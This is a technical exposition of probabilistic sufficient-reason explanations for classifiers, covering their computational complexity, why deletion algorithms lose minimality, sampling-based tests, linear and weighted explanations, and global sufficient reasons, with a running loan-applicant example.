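Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research in which people could hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory but could reason about only four or five interacting variables. Their example is a loan applicant whose strict explanation has six conditions, including citizenship, account age and length of employment. Two of the six, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30% of income, might preserve the approval with probability 0.98, which would give the applicant a readable explanation with a known error rate.

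The savings can be far larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) points out that even a 0.999999-sufficient reason can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest strict one. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 yes/no features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the classifier outputs 1 when the sum is at least 1,250. For the instance where every feature is 1, a strict explanation needs the first feature and 250 of the others. But if we fix only the first and set the other 999 by fair coin flips, the decision changes only when fewer than 250 of them are 1, which has a probability of less than one in 10⁵⁴.

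### Counting completions

One counterexample is enough to refute a strict explanation, but to refute a δ-sufficient reason we have to show that there are too many counterexamples, so the check becomes a counting problem. The relevant complexity class is PP (probabilistic polynomial time), which contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

The classifier from the hardness proof, κ(v, z) = φ(v) ∧ z, puts the all-0 instance in class 0, and the counterexamples are the instances with z = 1 and φ(v) true. If a share p of the assignments satisfies φ, the empty set preserves the decision with probability 1 − p/2. With δ = 3/4, the empty set therefore passes the check exactly when at most half of the assignments satisfy φ. The check is PP-complete when the classifier can be any polynomial-time function.

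PP contains both NP and co-NP and is probably much larger than either. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for PP can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including those in Σ2 and Π2.

Finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason requires choosing a set of features and then counting its completions. Deciding whether one exists with at most k features is therefore in NP^PP, the class of problems that are in NP given an oracle for PP. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that the problem is NP^PP-complete for CNF classifiers (as described in Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*). The strict version is Σ2-complete for general classifiers, so the weaker guarantee makes the exact problem harder.

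| Classifier and task | Strict guarantee | Probability at least δ |
|---|---|---|
| General: check a set | co-NP-complete | PP-complete |
| General: is there a set of at most k features? | Σ2-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Linear: check a set | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Decision tree: check a set | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree: find a subset-minimal set | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Decision tree: is there a set of at most k features? | NP-complete | NP-complete |

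### Why deletion fails

For decision trees, the check stays easy, but finding a subset-minimal set becomes hard. The deletion algorithm relies on monotonicity, which fails here because fixing one more feature can lower the probability.

Suppose δ = 0.5 and two features can each equal 1, 2 or 3. The decision is positive when both features equal 1 or neither does, so the instance (1,1) is positive.

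| Fixed features | Positive completions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| only the first | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| only the second | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| none | 5 of 9 | 5/9 |

The deletion algorithm starts with both features and keeps both, because dropping either one lowers the probability to 1/3. But the empty set has a probability of 5/9, which is high enough to make it the only subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason. Fixing just one feature at 1 gives a lower probability than fixing none because it rules out the four positive instances in which neither feature equals 1.

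This can also happen with yes/no features. An example by Arenas and colleagues amounts to a classifier that is positive unless exactly two of its three features are 1. For (1,1,1), the probability of a positive classification is 1/2 if any one or two features are fixed, but 5/8 if none are. Testing the removal of each feature separately is therefore no longer enough to prove that a set is minimal, and an algorithm may have to consider removing every combination of features.

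### The hardness proof for decision trees

Counting completions on a decision tree is easy because each completion reaches exactly one leaf. In the lender's tree with f1 = f3 = 1, half of the completions reach the leaf for f2 = 1, a quarter reach the leaf for f2 = 0 and f4 = 1, and a quarter reach the rejecting leaf. The first two leaves approve, so 3/4 of the completions are approved.

Arenas and colleagues nevertheless prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for decision trees unless P = NP. They start with a CNF formula and an assignment that fixes some of its variables. The problem is to decide whether some of these variables can be freed without lowering the expected number of true clauses, when every free variable is set by a coin flip. This is NP-hard even when each clause has at most two literals. The proof uses the clique problem, which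 is to decide whether a network contains a given number of points that are all linked to each other.

The next step turns the formula into a tree. Extra features at the top of the tree select one of the m clauses at random, and the tree then evaluates that clause. The probability of a positive decision is therefore the expected number of true clauses divided by m. The earlier question then becomes whether some smaller set of fixed features makes a positive decision at least as likely. A further construction turns this comparison into the problem of finding a minimal set for a given δ.

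Finding a smallest set is also hard for trees for every fixed δ, not just for δ = 1. Koriche and colleagues cite a result by Alexander Kozachinskiy that getting within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest size is NP-hard for any α > 0. Returning all n features already achieves a factor of n, so approximation doesn't help much.

Arenas and colleagues identify two kinds of tree that are easier:

- **Monotone trees.** For a positive decision, fixing a feature at 0 can only lower the probability, so we can free all such features at the start. Fixing a feature at 1 can never lower it, so deletion works on the features that are left.
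- **Trees with a bounded split number.** The split number is the largest number of features that any subtree shares with the rest of the tree. It is 2 for the lender's tree, because f3 and f4 appear in both main branches. If this number stays below a constant, an algorithm can find both minimal and smallest sets in polynomial time.

### Locally minimal explanations

We can also run the deletion algorithm anyway and accept weaker minimality. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a δ-sufficient reason locally minimal if dropping any single feature lowers the probability below δ. In the example with three-valued features, the set of both features is locally minimal even though the empty set is also δ-sufficient.

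For decision trees, binary decision diagrams and d-DNNF circuits, counting completions takes polynomial time, so deletion does too. Izza and colleagues tested deletion on decision trees, with up to 500 instances per dataset. The table gives the average number of features per explanation.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | Subset-minimal at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
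| Spambase | 141 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Chess endgames | 231 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 99.0% |
| Adult | 1,241 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 96.4% |
| Texture | 257 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 100% |
| Soybean | 219 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 98.5% |
| Dermatology | 71 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Letter | 3,261 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 100% |

The failure of monotonicity rarely mattered on these trees, since almost all the locally minimal sets were subset-minimal. They were also nearly as small as the smallest sets, which Izza and colleagues computed with an SMT solver. The solver took up to 18 seconds per explanation on average, while deletion took about a hundredth of a second or less.

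The relaxation helped more on some datasets than on others. On Spambase, allowing a 10% error shortened the average explanation by two thirds. On three of the other datasets, it removed less than half a feature on average.

Izza and colleagues also ran Anchors, which estimates the same kind of probability from samples, and set its target to 0.95. With uniformly distributed inputs, it did well on the chess data, where its explanations had 3.6 features and a probability of 0.97 on average. On Spambase, its explanations had 28 features and a probability of only 0.65, and each took almost 14 minutes to compute.

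### Testing with random completions

Random sampling can replace exact counting if an estimate is good enough. Suppose we draw N random completions of S and run the classifier on each. If a share q of all completions are counterexamples, the probability of drawing none of them is (1 − q)^N. With q = 1%, 299 draws reduce this probability to just under 5%.

| Share of counterexamples | Draws to find one with 95% probability | With 99.9% probability |
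|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

The number of draws doesn't depend on how many features the classifier has or how it works, so this test is suitable for large neural networks and black boxes.

If 299 draws produce no counterexample, we can reject the hypothesis that at least 1% of the completions are counterexamples, at a 5% risk of error. A set that is not 0.99-sufficient passes this test less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that a set that passes has a 95% chance of being 0.99-sufficient. If a lender tests 100 sets that are not 0.99-sufficient, up to five can be expected to pass, so an algorithm that makes many tests needs a lower risk for each one. With 50 tests, for example, 688 draws per test keep the total risk at or below 5%.

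The test can also reject sets that are 0.99-sufficient. If 0.5% of a set's completions are counterexamples, for example, 299 draws include at least one about 78% of the time. A counterexample proves only that the set doesn't always guarantee the decision. To avoid such rejections, the lender can estimate the probability from a larger number of draws. By a standard bound, 18,445 draws are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

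Sampling works well even though the exact problem is PP-complete, because the difficulty comes from cases close to the threshold. In the reduction from φ, one extra satisfying assignment out of 2^m can change the answer, and no feasible number of samples would detect it. Few users need to distinguish a probability of 0.75 from one 2⁻¹⁰⁰ smaller.

Missing rare counterexamples is a more serious limitation when they matter to someone. If the classifier rejects every applicant with one particular combination of values for 20 free yes/no features, a test with 299 draws has about one chance in 3,500 of finding such an applicant.

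The errors can also fall on one group. The lender's {f1, f3} preserves the approval with probability 3/4 because, among applicants with a job and a guarantor, the lender rejects everyone who has neither savings nor collateral and approves everyone else. The explanation is therefore false for everyone in the rejected group, rather than each applicant having a 25% risk of rejection. A higher δ makes such a group smaller, but the explanation is still false for everyone who remains in it.

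### Linear models

For linear models with yes/no features, counting completions is the only obstacle. For the earlier rule 4x1 + 3x2 − 2x3 + x4 > 2 and the positive instance (1,1,0,1), the strict explanation is {x1, x2}, but {x1} alone preserves the decision for seven of its eight completions.

Fixing the features in decreasing order of absolute weight is still the best strategy. If x1 or x2 is fixed and the other is left free, the two together contribute 7 to the score whenever the free one is 1. When the free one is 0, they contribute 4 if x1 is fixed and 3 if x2 is fixed, so fixing x1 is never worse. The smallest δ-sufficient reason for any positive decision can therefore be found by leaving out the features whose values in x lower the score and fixing the rest in this order until δ is reached.

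To check an explanation that allows some error, an algorithm has to count the completions that pass the classifier's threshold. If the weights are small integers, it can keep a table of how many completions reach each score. Izza and colleagues use such a table for naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a logarithm for each feature. They first round the logarithms to three decimal places. On a mushroom dataset with 23 features, strict explanations had 10.3 features on average. With δ = 0.95 and a target of at most seven features, explanations averaged 5.3 features, and the decision held with an average probability of 0.966. Each explanation took about a second to compute.

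When the weights are large, the table becomes too big, and exact counting is #P-complete. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* therefore allows a small tolerance around δ, so an estimate from random completions is enough. Koriche and colleagues call this polynomial-time approximation the main positive result so far on the complexity of probabilistic explanations.

### Explanations with weights

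In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues extended the idea to linear explanations of any black-box model. The explanation is a weighted sum with at most k nonzero weights, rather than a set of features, and it must exactly equal the model's output on x. For example, if a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, the explanation might be that a low debt ratio contributes −3 points and a short credit history contributes +11. A set containing these two features would not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

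For a yes/no decision, the relevance error of an explanation is the probability that a random input with the same weighted sum as x, the input being explained, gets a different decision. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues instead minimize the fidelity error. With outputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the fidelity error is a quarter of the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output. This average is easy to estimate from samples.

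The two errors are related because random inputs sometimes agree with x on all k features in the explanation. Such inputs have the same weighted sum as x, so they contribute equally to the fidelity error and the relevance error. If each feature keeps its value with probability r, at least a fraction rᵏ of all inputs have the same weighted sum as x. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by rᵏ.

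This bound is useful only near x. With four features and r = ½, the uniform distribution, it multiplies the fidelity error by 16, so an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.6 on a probability, which is at most 1 anyway. With r = 0.95, the factor is only about 1.2, but the guarantee then applies to inputs that differ from x on about one feature in twenty.

Koriche and colleagues solve the sampled problem either exactly, with mixed-integer programming, or approximately, with a faster polynomial-time algorithm. Both methods had a lower relevance error than LIME in the experiments, and their errors rarely differed by more than a few hundredths. The exact method proved its solutions optimal within seconds on small and medium datasets, but could not on the largest.

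### Averaging over all inputs

Monotonicity returns if we average the probability over all instances instead of fixing one. This average is the probability that two random inputs get the same class, given that they agree on S. Bassan and colleagues call S a global δ-sufficient reason if the average is at least δ.

| Fixed features | Probability for (1,1,1,1) | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
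| none | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| {f1} | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| {f1, f3} | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| {f1, f2} | 1 | 0.72 |
| {f1, f2, f3} | 1 | 0.81 |
| all four | 1 | 1 |

To see why the average never falls, take a group of applicants who agree on S, and suppose that a share g of them is approved. Two random members get the same decision with probability g² + (1 − g)². Adding a yes/no feature to S splits the group into two parts. If these contain shares P1 and P0 of the group and have approval rates g1 and g0, the average rises by

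2 × P1 × P0 × (g1 − g0)²

which can't be negative. For example, the lender approves 5/8 of applicants with a job and 1/4 of those without one, so fixing f1 raises the average by 2 × ½ × ½ × (3/8)², or about 0.07. In the example with three-valued features, fixing the first feature lowers the probability for (1,1) from 5/9 to 1/3, but the average over all inputs rises from 0.51 to 0.56.

The deletion algorithm therefore finds a subset-minimal global set. For a decision tree with independent features, Bassan and colleagues compute the average in polynomial time by going through all pairs of leaves. For any polynomial-time classifier, if the distribution is given by a dataset, they go through all pairs of rows. The minimal set is unique for δ = 1, but not always for smaller δ. For the lender, {f1, f2} and {f3, f4} are both minimal at δ = 0.7.

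They also prove that if the features are independent in the dataset, a greedy algorithm finds a global contrastive set whose size is within a factor logarithmic in the number of rows of the smallest possible. Independence is a very restrictive condition, because a dataset in which n yes/no features vary independently must contain all 2ⁿ combinations of their values. The logarithm of the number of rows therefore grows at least in proportion to n, so returning every feature would come with a similar guarantee.

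A global set also doesn't explain an individual decision. The set {f1, f2} passes with δ = 0.7, but for an approved applicant with no job, (0,1,1,1), it preserves the decision with probability only 1/4.

For neural networks and tree ensembles, finding a minimal set for an individual decision remains NP-hard even when the dataset has a single row. This doesn't contradict the fast algorithms for explanations that only have to hold on a sample, because the proof by Bassan and colleagues uses the dataset differently. It takes a formula φ that is false when all variables are 1, and a classifier that outputs 1 if φ is true or every feature is 1. Every feature is 1 in the instance x and 0 in the dataset's only row.

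To test a set S, we run the classifier on an input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from the row. A proper subset of the features passes exactly when this input satisfies φ, so the full set is minimal exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Testing one set takes a single run of the classifier, but the one row can produce 2ⁿ different inputs, and the hard part is finding a set that passes.

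The sample-based algorithms avoid this difficulty because they never create new inputs. They only look at rows that already agree with x on S.
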